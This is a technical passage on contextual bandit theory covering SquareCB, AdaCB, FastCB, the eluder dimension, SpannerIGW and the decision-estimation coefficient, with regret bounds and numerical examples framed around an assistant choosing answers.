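Foster and Rakhlin prove matching lower bounds in a more restricted setting. Contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Each of the K actions has its own function $g_a$ from a base class G, with $f(x,a) = g_a(x)$, and any combination of K functions from G is allowed. The bounds use ordinary entropy, defined on fixed samples.

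Suppose the entropy of G grows as $\varepsilon^{-p}$ for some p > 0. By their Theorem 2, G can be modified slightly, keeping the same entropy growth up to logarithms, so that every algorithm has expected decision regret of at least order $T^{(1+p)/(2+p)}$, up to logarithmic factors, on some realizable problem with two actions.

A rough calculation for functions on [0, 1] with bounded slope, where p = 1, shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the contexts are divided into 100 intervals, and in each one either action may be the better one, by about 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.01 in noisy losses takes about 10,000 observations, which is how many rounds each interval gets in a run of a million. The learner can therefore barely tell which action is better before the run ends, and it loses about 0.01 in a constant fraction of the rounds, for a total of about 10,000, or $T^{2/3}$. Wider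 intervals would allow larger differences, but the learner would detect them sooner. Narrower intervals would make the differences smaller, so the learner would lose less in each round.

Theorem 3 gives the corresponding upper bound. For every such G there is an oracle with which SquareCB has regret of order

$$(KT)^{\frac{1+p}{2+p}} + \sqrt{K^2\,T\log(1/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, again up to logarithms. The oracle runs exponential weights on a finite cover of G. It doesn't know the distribution of contexts, so it keeps refining the cover as contexts arrive. Foster and Rakhlin call SquareCB universal because some choice of oracle always reaches the optimal rate. For neural networks with suitably bounded weights, where p = 2, that rate is $T^{3/4}$, but an oracle that lists a cover is impractical.

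The two theorems match only in their dependence on T, since the lower bound covers two actions and the upper bound grows with K. Foster and Rakhlin expect that settling the dependence on K will require finer measures of complexity. If the functions for different actions are not separate, Foster and Rakhlin can match the rate for independent contexts only when p is at least 1.

### A hard regression problem with an easy decision

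Choosing actions can be trivial even for a class whose losses are impossible to predict, so the difficulty of prediction does not always determine the difficulty of choosing actions. It did for the bisecting thresholds, where the learner could neither predict nor decide.

Suppose there are two actions, and action 1 is always better by exactly 1/4. Its own loss can be anything between 0 and 3/4, so F contains every function of the form

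$$f(x,1) = g(x), \qquad f(x,2) = g(x) + \tfrac14 .$$

For the assistant, g could be the user's mood. Users asking about a late refund give every answer low ratings and users asking for a joke give every answer high ratings, but both groups prefer the shorter answer by the same amount.

No context appears twice, and nature sets g(x) to 0 or 3/4 by a separate coin flip for each context. Past losses then say nothing about the next one. The best forecast for action 1 is 3/8, which is off by 3/8 every time, and the same is true of 5/8 for action 2. Whichever action the learner plays, the expected squared error is at least 9/64, or about 0.14, in every round. The total is at least 0.14T, and Theorem 1 then gives a bound of at least

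$$4\sqrt{2T\times 0.14\,T} \;\approx\; 2.1\,T,$$

although no learner can lose more than T/4 here. A learner that always plays action 1 has no regret at all and needs no data, because every function in F recommends that action.

The loose bound can also lead to a poor choice of γ. For this oracle error, Theorem 1 sets γ to about 3.8. Even if the oracle always predicts the gap of 1/4 exactly, SquareCB then plays action 2 with probability 0.34 and loses about 0.085 per round, however long it runs. With γ = 1,000 it would lose about 0.001 per round. Errors in the level common to both actions cancel when the learner compares the actions, but they add to the total squared error just as errors in the difference do. We therefore cannot tell from the total alone that a larger γ would be better.

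For a given class, a small oracle regret guarantees a small decision regret, but the decision regret can be small even when the oracle regret is large. Theorem 2 is consistent with this because it gives every action a separate function. Observing action 1 therefore provides no information about action 2, whereas the shared offset links the two actions.

### Regret when the best action is clearly better

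The bounds in the table also do not depend on how much better the best action is than the others. A problem has a uniform gap Δ if, in every context, the best action's mean loss is at least Δ lower than every other action's. In a bandit without contexts, such a gap reduces the achievable regret from order $\sqrt{KT}$ to order $K\log T/\Delta$. For ten actions, a million rounds and a gap of 1/4, these expressions are about 3,200 and 550.

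Foster and Rakhlin's Theorem 4 shows that no contextual bandit algorithm can guarantee regret of order $K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)/\Delta$, which would be $K\log|F|/\Delta$ for a finite class. For every $T$, there is a class of at most $\sqrt{2T}$ functions with two actions such that any algorithm has expected regret of at least $\sqrt{T}/16$ on some realizable problem with gap $1/4$ and noiseless losses.

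A variation on the defectors shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 contexts and each appears 1,000 times. Action 1 always has loss 1/2. Under the base function, action 2 has loss 3/4 in every context. The i-th defector is the same except in context i, where action 2 has loss 1/4. The two actions' losses differ by 1/4 in every context under every function, and playing action 1 gives no information about which function is true.

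Let $q_i$ be the probability that the learner ever tries action 2 in context i when the base function is true. Each such trial adds 1/4 to the regret. If the $q_i$ average at least 1/2, the expected regret under the base function is at least 1,000 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 125. Otherwise, $q_i$ is below 1/2 for some context i. Suppose the i-th defector is true. Until the learner tries action 2 in context i, it sees exactly what it would have seen under the base function, so with probability above 1/2 it never tries action 2 there. It then incurs regret of 1/4 in each of the 1,000 rounds with that context, so the expected regret is above 125. In both cases, the expected regret is at least 125, which is $\sqrt{T}/8$.

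The class has 1,001 functions, so $K\log|F|/\Delta$ is about 55. The difference is modest at this scale, but over ten billion rounds the lower bound in Theorem 4 is 6,250, while $K\log|F|/\Delta$ is about 95 for a class of the permitted size. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that, without further assumptions, the best one can hope for is a bound that grows with $|F|/\Delta$, which is useless for rich classes because $|F|$ is exponentially large.

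One way around the theorem is to assume a gap between policies instead of actions, meaning that the best policy's average loss is lower than every other policy's by some margin. In the example, however, this margin is only 1/4,000, because two policies can differ in a single context out of 1,000.

### Eluder dimension

A useful gap-dependent bound needs a property that the defectors lack. One candidate is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 to analyse optimistic algorithms. It measures how many times a function class can still surprise a learner at a new input after the learner has fitted it to all earlier inputs. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, define it through sequences of context-action pairs $z_1, \dots, z_m$ in which, for every i, some function $f_i$ in F satisfies

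$$|f_i(z_i) - f^\star(z_i)| > \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j<i}\bigl(f_i(z_j) - f^\star(z_j)\bigr)^2 \le \Delta^2 .$$

The first condition means that $f_i$ is clearly wrong at the new input, and the second that it was nearly right on all earlier inputs combined. The eluder dimension at scale Δ is the length of the longest such sequence at that scale or any larger one.

With 1,000 defectors, the sequence can include action 2 in every context. Each defector is wrong by 1/2 in its own context and exact everywhere else, so the eluder dimension is 1,000, although log|F| is about 7.

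Linear functions behave very differently. Let $f(z) = \theta z$, with θ and z between −1 and 1, let $f^\star$ be 0, and take the scale 0.1. A slope that is nearly right on the earlier inputs can be clearly wrong at the new one only if $z_i^2$ exceeds the sum of all the earlier squares. That sum therefore more than doubles with every new input. It starts above 0.01, and no square can exceed 1, so the sequence has at most eight inputs. In d dimensions, the eluder dimension is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

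Under adversarial contexts, Foster and colleagues show that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order

$$\frac{E\,\log|F|}{\Delta}$$

up to logarithmic factors in T, where E is the eluder dimension at scale Δ/2. They also show that any algorithm with reasonable regret on all problems in the class must pay at least a constant times $E'/\Delta$ on some of them, where E′ is a weaker version of the dimension. The eluder dimension therefore matters for gap-dependent regret even though SquareCB's worst-case bound doesn't involve it. However, the optimistic algorithm does not keep the worst-case bound of $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ when the dimension is large. A small eluder dimension is also a strong assumption. According to Foster and Rakhlin, it is essentially known only for linear models, generalized linear models and classes with few contexts.

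### How AdaCB adapts to the gap

Less structure is enough when contexts are drawn independently. In the earlier threshold problem, action 1 has loss 0 or 1 and action 2 always has loss 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. The eluder dimension is infinite because an endless sequence of contexts can approach θ from one side, and at each step some other threshold agrees with θ on every earlier context but not on the new one. But if contexts are uniform on [0, 1], then once the learner has estimated θ to within 0.01, the better action is uncertain for at most 2% of them.

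The policy disagreement coefficient measures this. For a given ε, it considers all policies that choose a different action from the best policy in at most a fraction ε of contexts. The fraction of contexts in which at least one of these policies differs from the best one is then divided by ε. The coefficient θ(ε) is the largest such ratio at ε or any larger value. For uniform thresholds it is 2. With 1,000 equally likely contexts and their defectors, it is 1,000, because each defector differs from the best policy in one context, but together they differ from it in all 1,000.

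AdaCB, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues, uses this structure by exploring only where there is still doubt. It works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch it:

1. fits a function to the past data by least squares,
2. finds the set of functions in F whose squared error is close to the minimum,
3. chooses γ for the epoch from the amount of disagreement that remains.

In each round, an action is a candidate if it is the best action under at least one function in the set of plausible functions. AdaCB applies inverse gap weighting to the candidates only. Once a context has only one candidate left, AdaCB plays it and stops exploring in that context. SquareCB, by contrast, gives every action a positive probability in every round.

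One version of AdaCB lowers γ, and so explores more, when few contexts are in dispute or when the number is falling quickly. Exploration is then affordable because most rounds require none. Its expected regret is of order

$$\min_{\varepsilon>0}\,\max\Bigl\{\varepsilon\Delta T,\; \frac{\theta(\varepsilon)\,K\log|F|}{\Delta}\Bigr\},$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of settling for a policy that is wrong in a fraction ε of contexts by about Δ, and the second is the cost of finding such a policy. Since θ(ε) is never more than 1/ε, the best ε always gives at most $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$. AdaCB therefore keeps the worst-case rate and doesn't need to know the gap or the coefficient in advance. For the thresholds, taking log|F| to be about 14 for a fine grid, the second term is about 110, while the worst-case rate over a million rounds is about 5,300.

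A second version uses disagreement between predicted values instead of between policies. Its coefficient is at most d for linear functions of d features, whatever the distribution of contexts, and at most four times the eluder dimension for nearly all classes. In the linear case, the regret is of order $dK\log|F|/\Delta$, or the worst-case rate if that is smaller. For 20 features, ten actions and a gap of 1/4, with $d\log T$ in place of $\log|F|$, the gap-dependent bound falls below the worst-case bound only after about 20 million rounds, ignoring constants.

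Foster and colleagues prove that, for suitably constructed classes, no algorithm can do much better than either of these disagreement-based bounds. The user has to choose one version in advance, and finding a single method with both guarantees remains an open problem.

AdaCB is also more complex than SquareCB. It requires independent contexts and stored data, and it finds the candidate actions through repeated calls to a least-squares oracle. This takes roughly K calls per context if F is convex, and the bound for general classes is about $KT^2$. Foster and colleagues tested it on more than 500 datasets and report that it typically performed comparably to or better than existing methods, especially on hard datasets with many actions.

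### Log loss and regret that shrinks with the best policy's loss

A problem can also be easy because the best policy rarely does badly. Suppose its average loss is 0.01, so that its total loss L* over a million rounds is 10,000. SquareCB's bound is the same as it would be if L* were 500,000. For FastCB, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, prove an expected regret of order

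$$\sqrt{L^\star K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T)} + K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T)$ is the oracle's regret under log loss. For a finite class, this is at most log|F|. The contexts may again be adversarial, and no gap is necessary.

FastCB changes SquareCB in two ways. The oracle minimizes log loss instead of squared error, and each action other than the best-looking action b gets the probability

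$$p_a = \frac{\hat y_b}{K\hat y_b + \gamma(\hat y_a - \hat y_b)} .$$

If $\hat y_b$, the lowest predicted loss, is positive, dividing the numerator and denominator by it gives ordinary inverse gap weighting with each gap divided by $\hat y_b$. With γ = 100 and predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the second and third answers get probabilities of about 0.019 and 0.005. If the predicted losses are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.42, the gaps are the same, but the probabilities fall to about 0.002 and 0.0005. Ordinary inverse gap weighting would use 0.077 and 0.023 in both cases.

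Exploring so little when predicted losses are small is safe only if small predictions are accurate relative to their size. The one-round inequality for this rule therefore measures errors differently. For γ of at least 2K, Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that

$$\sum_a p_a(f_a - f_{a^\star}) \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma}\sum_a p_a f_a \;+\; 7\gamma\sum_a p_a\frac{(\hat y_a - f_a)^2}{\hat y_a + f_a}.$$

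The first term is proportional to the learner's own expected loss and replaces SquareCB's fixed term 2K/γ. The ratio in the second term is closely related to the triangular discrimination, a distance between probability distributions. Predicting 0.01 when the true mean is 0.03 gives a ratio of 0.01, while predicting 0.49 when the true mean is 0.51 gives 0.0004, although the squared error is the same. The ratio is at most twice the prediction's expected excess log loss.

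Adding up the rounds bounds the expected regret by

$$\frac{5K}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[L_T] + 14\gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T),$$

where $L_T$ is the learner's total loss. That loss is itself L* plus the regret. If γ is at least 10K, the regret on the right side has a coefficient of at most 1/2, so we can move it to the left and double what remains. This gives

$$\frac{10K L^\star}{\gamma} + 28\gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T),$$

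and the best γ balances the two terms. A learner that doesn't know L* can estimate it from its own losses and restart with a new γ each time the estimate doubles.

With ten actions, a million functions, a million rounds and L* = 10,000, FastCB's bound without constants is about 1,300, compared with 12,000 for SquareCB. With the proven constants of 40 and 600, FastCB's bound is about 130,000, slightly worse than the 125,000 from Theorem 1. Over 100 million rounds with the same average loss, FastCB's bound is about 553,000, compared with 1.25 million from Theorem 1.

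### Why squared error misses small losses

Foster and Krishnamurthy show that changing the exploration rule alone would not be enough, because least squares fails even in an easier problem without exploration. The learner gets n independent examples with the losses of all actions, fits a function by least squares, and then chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss in each context. For every n above 10⁸, they construct a problem with two contexts, two actions and two functions in which the best policy's average loss is at most 128/n. But with probability at least 1/10, the fitted policy's average loss exceeds the best policy's by at least $1/(32\sqrt{n})$. For ten billion examples, this excess is at least 24 times the best policy's loss. Fitting the same data with log loss gives an excess of order 1/n.

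Squared error fails here because it treats noisy and nearly noiseless observations alike. If a few examples have very noisy losses, their random fluctuations can outweigh small but reliable differences elsewhere, and those small differences matter most when the best policy's loss is close to zero. For an outcome of 0 or 1 with mean f, the variance is f(1 − f), and the expected excess log loss of a nearby prediction is approximately

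$$\frac{(\hat y - f)^2}{2f(1-f)} .$$

Log loss thus weights each squared error by the inverse of the noise, without the learner having to estimate the noise separately.

For some function classes, regret is larger under log loss than under squared error. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, Foster and Krishnamurthy cite an optimal rate of $T^{1/2}$ under log loss, compared with $T^{1/3}$ under squared error. If L* is of order T, FastCB's bound for this class grows as $T^{3/4}$, while SquareCB's grows as $T^{2/3}$.

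### What the experiments found

Foster and Krishnamurthy compared three methods on the multiclass datasets from a collection of over 500 classification problems. They turned each dataset into a bandit problem in which the learner guesses a label and observes a loss of 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. The methods, all run in Vowpal Wabbit, were SquareCB with a linear model and squared error, SquareCB with logistic regression, and FastCB with logistic regression. In each method, γ grew over time according to one of twelve schedules.

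For each pair of methods, they counted the datasets on which the first had a significantly lower average loss over the run and subtracted the number on which the second did.

| Comparison | Settings tuned for each dataset | Same γ schedule for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SquareCB, logistic against squared error | +55 | +54 |
| FastCB against SquareCB with squared error | +66 | +64 |
| FastCB against SquareCB with logistic | +11 | +3 |

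Most of the improvement came from changing the oracle, which doesn't require changing SquareCB's exploration rule. But the oracles differ in model as well as loss, because logistic regression also keeps its predictions between 0 and 1, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is due to log loss.

FastCB's exploration rule helped mainly where the theory predicts, on datasets where the best policy has low loss. With settings tuned for each dataset, FastCB and SquareCB with logistic regression differed significantly on 17 datasets, and FastCB did better on 14 of them. The best policy's average loss was at most 0.2 on 12 of those 14. Foster and Krishnamurthy suggest that FastCB may do worse elsewhere because its one-round inequality has larger constants. They left AdaCB and other adaptive methods out of the comparison, expecting that those methods' techniques could be combined with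 FastCB.

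## Large action sets and the decision-estimation coefficient

SquareCB's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of actions. This factor is about 3 with ten candidate answers, but 1,000 with a million, which makes the bound larger than the number of rounds in any run of realistic length.

No reduction that works with every oracle can avoid the factor K. In a bandit without contexts where one of K actions is better than the rest by a small Δ, a learner needs about 1/Δ² trials of an action to detect the difference. Trying one action gives no information about the others, so the search takes about K/Δ² rounds. If Δ is $\sqrt{K/T}$, the search takes about all T rounds, and the learner loses about Δ in most of them, or $\sqrt{KT}$ in total. For 1,000 actions and a million rounds, that is about 32,000. With exponential weights the oracle regret is below 14, so a bound of $\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$,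 without the factor K, would be about 3,700, which no learner can achieve.

For some classes, such as linear functions, the dependence of regret on K can be reduced to a power of log K. Foster and Rakhlin doubt that an efficient reduction can achieve this wherever it is statistically possible. They cite a computational lower bound in *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* by Abernethy and colleagues (2013), which they take to suggest that no efficient reduction of SquareCB's type can replace the power of K with log K. This evidence concerns only general-purpose reductions, so a method can still do better by using known structure in the action set.

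SquareCB ignores such structure even when it is obvious. Suppose the assistant has two candidate answers with predicted losses of 0.2 and 0.6. With γ = 100, it shows the worse one with probability 1/42, or about 2%. If we add 999 paraphrases of the worse answer with the same predicted loss, the assistant shows some version of it 53% of the time, even if γ rises in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, to about 2,240. *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect on a text dataset with 311 actions, where adding 1,024 copies of one action reduced SquareCB's average reward from about 0.124 to about 0.085.

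### The coefficient

The one-round inequality for K actions allows the true losses to be any K numbers. If F contains only functions with some structure, nature has fewer choices, and a different rule may guarantee less regret. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much less. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced it for a more general setting. For bandits it has a squared-error version, which in terms of losses is

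$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(F) = \sup_{x,\,\hat y}\;\inf_{p}\;\sup_{f\in F}\;\sum_a p_a\Bigl[f(x,a)-\min_{a'}f(x,a')-\gamma\,(\hat y_a-f(x,a))^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\hat y$ ranges over the predictions of averages of functions in F. This is the game behind inverse gap weighting, with γ in place of γ/4 and the true losses restricted to F. Running inverse gap weighting with parameter 4γ therefore guarantees a coefficient of at most K/(2γ). When F contains all functions, the lower bound for that game shows that order K/γ is the best possible.

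Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D) is the algorithm that follows from the definition. In each round it:

1. asks the oracle for its predictions in the current context,
2. computes the distribution p that achieves the infimum for these predictions,
3. draws an action from p and updates the oracle with the observed loss.

Its regret bound takes one line to prove. The true function $f^\star$ belongs to F, so the expected regret in a round is at most the coefficient plus γ times the expected squared error $D_t$. Adding up the rounds and applying the oracle's guarantee gives

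$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{CB}}(T)] \;\le\; T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(F) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

The learner doesn't have to solve the minimax problem exactly. Any rule with a proven bound on its worst case can replace step 2, and that bound then replaces the coefficient. With K/(2γ), the best γ gives $\sqrt{2KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, so SquareCB is a case of E2D with a closed-form rule. (Predictors trained in batches need another version of the coefficient.)

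The regret rate depends on how fast the coefficient falls as γ grows. If the coefficient is C/γ, regret is of order $\sqrt{CT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. Exploring at a fixed rate only guarantees a coefficient of at most $\sqrt{C/\gamma}$, and choosing γ to minimize the regret bound then gives the slower rate $T^{2/3}$.

The coefficient also gives a useful bound for the example in which users' moods made the losses unpredictable but answer 1 was always better. Theorem 1's bound was useless there. For that class the coefficient is zero for every γ, because always playing answer 1 has no regret under any function in F. The bound for E2D is then γ times the oracle regret, and we can make γ as small as we like.

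### Losses that are linear in known features

Suppose each action has a known vector of d features, $\phi(x,a)$, and the loss is $\langle\phi(x,a),\,g(x)\rangle$ for some unknown function g. For the assistant, the features could be an embedding of each answer from a pre-trained language model, and g could be a neural network that maps the prompt to a weight for each feature. The loss must be linear in the features, but it may depend on the prompt in any way that the network can represent.

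Foster and Rakhlin solved a special case in which the actions are all vectors of length at most 1 and the features are the actions themselves. The action with the lowest predicted loss is the unit vector pointing away from the predicted vector $\hat y$, and its predicted loss is $-\|\hat y\|$. Their learner usually plays this action. With probability $\beta/\|\hat y\|$, or 1/2 if that is smaller, it instead plays a random coordinate direction with a random sign, whose predicted loss averages zero. Exploring therefore raises the expected predicted loss by at most $\beta$ per round. With $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)/T}$, regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, even though there are infinitely many actions.

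Arbitrary action sets have no coordinate directions to explore, so the learner needs another way to choose informative actions. For a distribution q over actions, let $V(q)=\sum_a q_a\phi_a\phi_a^\top$, and let v be the difference between the predicted and the true vector. The prediction error on action a is then $\langle\phi_a,v\rangle$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\langle\phi_a,v\rangle^2 \;\le\; \bigl(\phi_a^\top V(q)^{-1}\phi_a\bigr)\sum_{a'}q_{a'}\langle\phi_{a'},v\rangle^2 .$$

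Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution q, called a G-optimal design, keeps the first factor at or below d for every action. With 20 features, the squared error on any of a million answers is at most 20 times the average squared error under q. A uniform distribution over K unrelated actions guarantees only a factor of K.

Mixing such a design with the greedy action at a fixed rate leads to $T^{2/3}$ regret. Zhu and colleagues reach $\sqrt{T}$ regret with SpannerIGW, which combines the design with inverse gap weighting. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the design replaces the dependence on the number of actions with a dependence on $d$, and inverse gap weighting makes the coefficient fall as $1/\gamma$.

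### SpannerIGW step by step

Let $u_a$ be the predicted gap between action a and the best-looking action b. In each round, SpannerIGW:

1. gets the predicted vector $\hat g(x)$ from the oracle and finds b,
2. shrinks the features of each action to $\bar\phi_a=\phi_a/\sqrt{1+\eta u_a}$, so that actions with large gaps count for less,
3. finds d actions whose shrunken features span all the others,
4. forms a distribution q with probability 1/2 on b and the other 1/2 spread equally over the d actions,
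5. plays each action with probability $p_a=q_a/(\lambda+\eta u_a)$, where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1,
6. updates the oracle with the observed loss.

A suitable λ always exists between 1/2 and 1, because the sum is at most 1 at λ = 1, and action b alone contributes at least 1 at λ = 1/2.

The learner can play at most d + 1 different actions in a round, and the truly best action $a^\star$ may not be among them. The proof has to show that its loss is still predictable. Suppose the design in step 4 keeps the factor in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound at or below m for the shrunken features. The expected regret again splits into the cost of exploring, minus the predicted gap $u^\star$ of $a^\star$, plus prediction errors. Exploring costs at most 1/(2η). If D is the expected squared error, the errors on the actions played add at most γD/2 + 1/(2γ). For $a^\star$, Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the error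 by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}D+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\phi_{a^\star}^\top V(p)^{-1}\phi_{a^\star} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}D+\frac{m}{\gamma}\,(1+\eta u^\star).$$

The inequality holds because $p_a$ is at least half the design's probability divided by $1+\eta u_a$, the same weighting that shrinking the features produces. With $\eta = \gamma/m$, the last term is $m/\gamma+u^\star$, and $u^\star$ cancels, just as it did for $K$ separate actions. The remaining terms total at most $2m/\gamma$, so an exact optimal design gives a coefficient of order $d/\gamma$.

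Computing an exact optimal design is NP-hard in general, so step 3 uses a barycentric spanner, a set of d actions such that every other feature vector is a combination of theirs with coefficients between −C and C, for a constant C such as 2. The uniform distribution over a spanner has m of at most C²d², which is larger than the bound for an exact optimal design by a factor of order d. The efficient version's regret is of order $d\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$. With 20 features and C = 2, the proof above gives 3,200/γ, compared with K/(2γ) for ordinary inverse gap weighting, so the guarantee is better only with more than 6,400 actions.

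To find a spanner, the algorithm starts with d linearly independent actions and keeps replacing one of them with another action as long as this increases the volume they span by a constant factor. When the other d − 1 actions are fixed, the volume is the absolute value of a linear function of the new action's features. With the original features, the best replacement therefore maximizes $\langle\phi_a,\theta\rangle$ for some vector θ or for −θ. Hashing methods can search a large collection for such an action without scanning all of it, and for some combinatorial sets, such as the matchings in a graph, standard algorithms find one in polynomial time.

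With the shrunken features, the algorithm must maximize $\langle\phi_a,\theta\rangle^2/(1+\eta u_a)$, which isn't linear. Zhu and colleagues get around this with a line search. For any z and any positive v,

$$\frac{z^2}{v}=\max_{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(2\varepsilon z-\varepsilon^2 v\bigr).$$

For a fixed ε, the expression in brackets is linear in the features because the predicted gap is. The algorithm runs one ordinary search for each ε on a grid and keeps the best action it finds.

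With d features, each round takes on the order of d³ searches and d⁴ arithmetic operations, up to logarithmic factors, plus the work of the regression oracle. Apart from the searches, neither running time nor memory depends on the number of actions. However, d³ is already 125,000 with 50 features.

In the experiments, adding copies of an action had no effect on SpannerIGW. On a dataset with 14,031 possible labels and 50 features, the 90% confidence interval for its average reward with a neural network was 0.0112 to 0.0122, compared with 0.0104 to 0.0113 for SquareCB. These intervals overlap slightly, but with a simpler model they were separate. A supervised learner reached about 0.037, so both methods lost considerable reward by having to explore. Zhu and colleagues used the version that explores at a fixed rate on their largest dataset, which had 2.8 million actions and 800 features. When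 it picked five actions per round, its reward was 0.44, compared with roughly 0.19 for an earlier tree-based method, but each example took 160 milliseconds instead of 8.

### A benchmark that spreads its choices

Without useful features, a learner can still avoid the dependence on K if it is compared with a weaker benchmark. Smoothed regret uses as its benchmark the best distribution q that satisfies $q_a\le\mu_a/h$ for every action a, where μ is a base distribution over actions, such as the uniform one. With uniform μ and h = 0.01, q must cover at least 1% of the actions, so a single excellent action among a million hardly affects the benchmark.

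A small change to inverse gap weighting suits this benchmark. The learner draws an action a from μ and plays it with probability $1/(1+2h\gamma u_a)$; otherwise it plays b. To see why this works, split the regret as before. Exploring costs at most 1/(2hγ), and the errors on the learner's own actions add at most γD/2 + 1/(2γ). The errors on the benchmark's actions add at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}D+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_a\frac{q_a^2}{p_a} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}D+\frac{1}{2h\gamma}+\sum_a q_a u_a ,$$

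because $p_a$ is at least $\mu_a/(1+2h\gamma u_a)$ and $q_a/\mu_a$ is at most 1/h. The last sum cancels the benchmark's predicted gap, and the coefficient is at most 3/(2hγ). With uniform μ and h = 1/K, the benchmark may choose any single action, and the bound is of order K/γ again.

Here are the cases side by side. The last column ignores constants and assumes a million rounds and an oracle regret of 28.

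| Setting | Coefficient | Decision regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | $K/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ | 529,000 (K = 10,000) |
| Linear in d features, optimal design | $d/\gamma$ | $\sqrt{dT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ | 24,000 (d = 20) |
| Linear in d features, spanner | $d^2/\gamma$ | $d\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ | 106,000 (d = 20) |
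| Smoothed benchmark | $1/(h\gamma)$ | $\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)/h}$ | 53,000 (h = 0.01) |

Regret can be large even when a few parameters describe the losses. For example, if the reward is a linear score with negative values replaced by zero, it has only d parameters, but Foster, Kakade and colleagues derive a lower bound on regret of order $2^d$, which is about a million for 20 features. The bound is this large because most actions have a reward of exactly zero, so trying them doesn't show where the good ones are.

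### Why multi-step problems need the whole outcome

In a multi-step problem, the learner chooses a policy for an entire episode, and each action affects what happens next. For example, each answer an assistant gives in a long conversation changes what the user writes. An accurate prediction of the mean loss can be useless in such problems.

An episode of 20 steps with two actions at each step has about a million action sequences to try. If one sequence leads to a loss of 0 and all others lead to a loss of 1, a predictor that always outputs 1 has zero squared error on every sequence except the right one. But if the learner also sees after each step whether it is still on the right path, a wrong action shows that the other one was correct, so the learner finds the whole sequence after at most 20 failed episodes. Estimating the mean total loss discards these observations. Foster and colleagues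 note that in general, learning from total rewards alone takes a number of episodes exponential in the episode length, while learning from the full record takes only a polynomial number when there are few states and actions.

The general coefficient therefore replaces functions with models. A model M specifies, for each decision π, the probability distribution M(π) of everything the learner observes. Write $f^M(\pi)$ for the expected loss and $\pi_M$ for the best decision under M. For a class $\mathcal M$ of models and an estimated model $\bar M$, the coefficient is

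$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_p\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Bigl[f^M(\pi)-f^M(\pi_M)-\gamma\,D_H^2\bigl(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the sum of $(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)})^2$ over all outcomes $o$. For two distributions of a 0-or-1 loss with means 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.0101, almost the same as the squared difference in means, 0.01. It can be much larger than the squared difference when the distributions have similar means but differ in other ways.

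Even one-step problems can contain hidden information like this. Foster and colleagues describe a bandit in which the best action's reward contains a code, in its far decimal places, that identifies the action as the best. With 1,000 actions, a learner can find the code by trying each action once. A learner that tracks only the mean rewards would need about ten million trials to detect a gap of 0.01.

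E2D works as before, with an oracle that outputs a model in each round. Its regret is at most T times the largest coefficient plus γ times the oracle's total Hellinger error. For a finite class, Bayesian averaging keeps that error to at most $\log|\mathcal M|$ in expectation. Estimation is harder because the oracle must now predict complete outcomes instead of their means. For bandits where only the means matter, Zhu and colleagues prefer squared error because it gives tighter guarantees. The minimax problem in each round can also be hard to solve when the decisions are policies.

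### Lower bounds and the remaining gap

The coefficient also limits what any algorithm can achieve. The 2021 lower bound starts from a reference model and the average distribution of the decisions an algorithm would make if that model were true. By the definition of the coefficient, the class contains an alternative under which this distribution has high regret relative to how much it reveals about the difference between the two models. The algorithm then loses a lot if it fails to detect the alternative, and it also loses a lot while it collects enough information to do so. Up to logarithmic factors, some model in the class causes regret of at least

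$$\max_{\gamma}\,\min\{T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\;\gamma\}$$

with moderate probability, where γ is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. With a coefficient of K/γ, the two terms are equal at $\gamma=\sqrt{KT}$, which gives the familiar rate for K actions.

Three gaps remained between this lower bound and the upper bound. The lower bound used a coefficient restricted to alternatives close to the reference model, and even closer ones when bounding expected regret. It also required reference models to belong to the class, while the upper bound allowed mixtures of models too. Finally, the upper bound included the oracle's estimation error, which the lower bound lacked.

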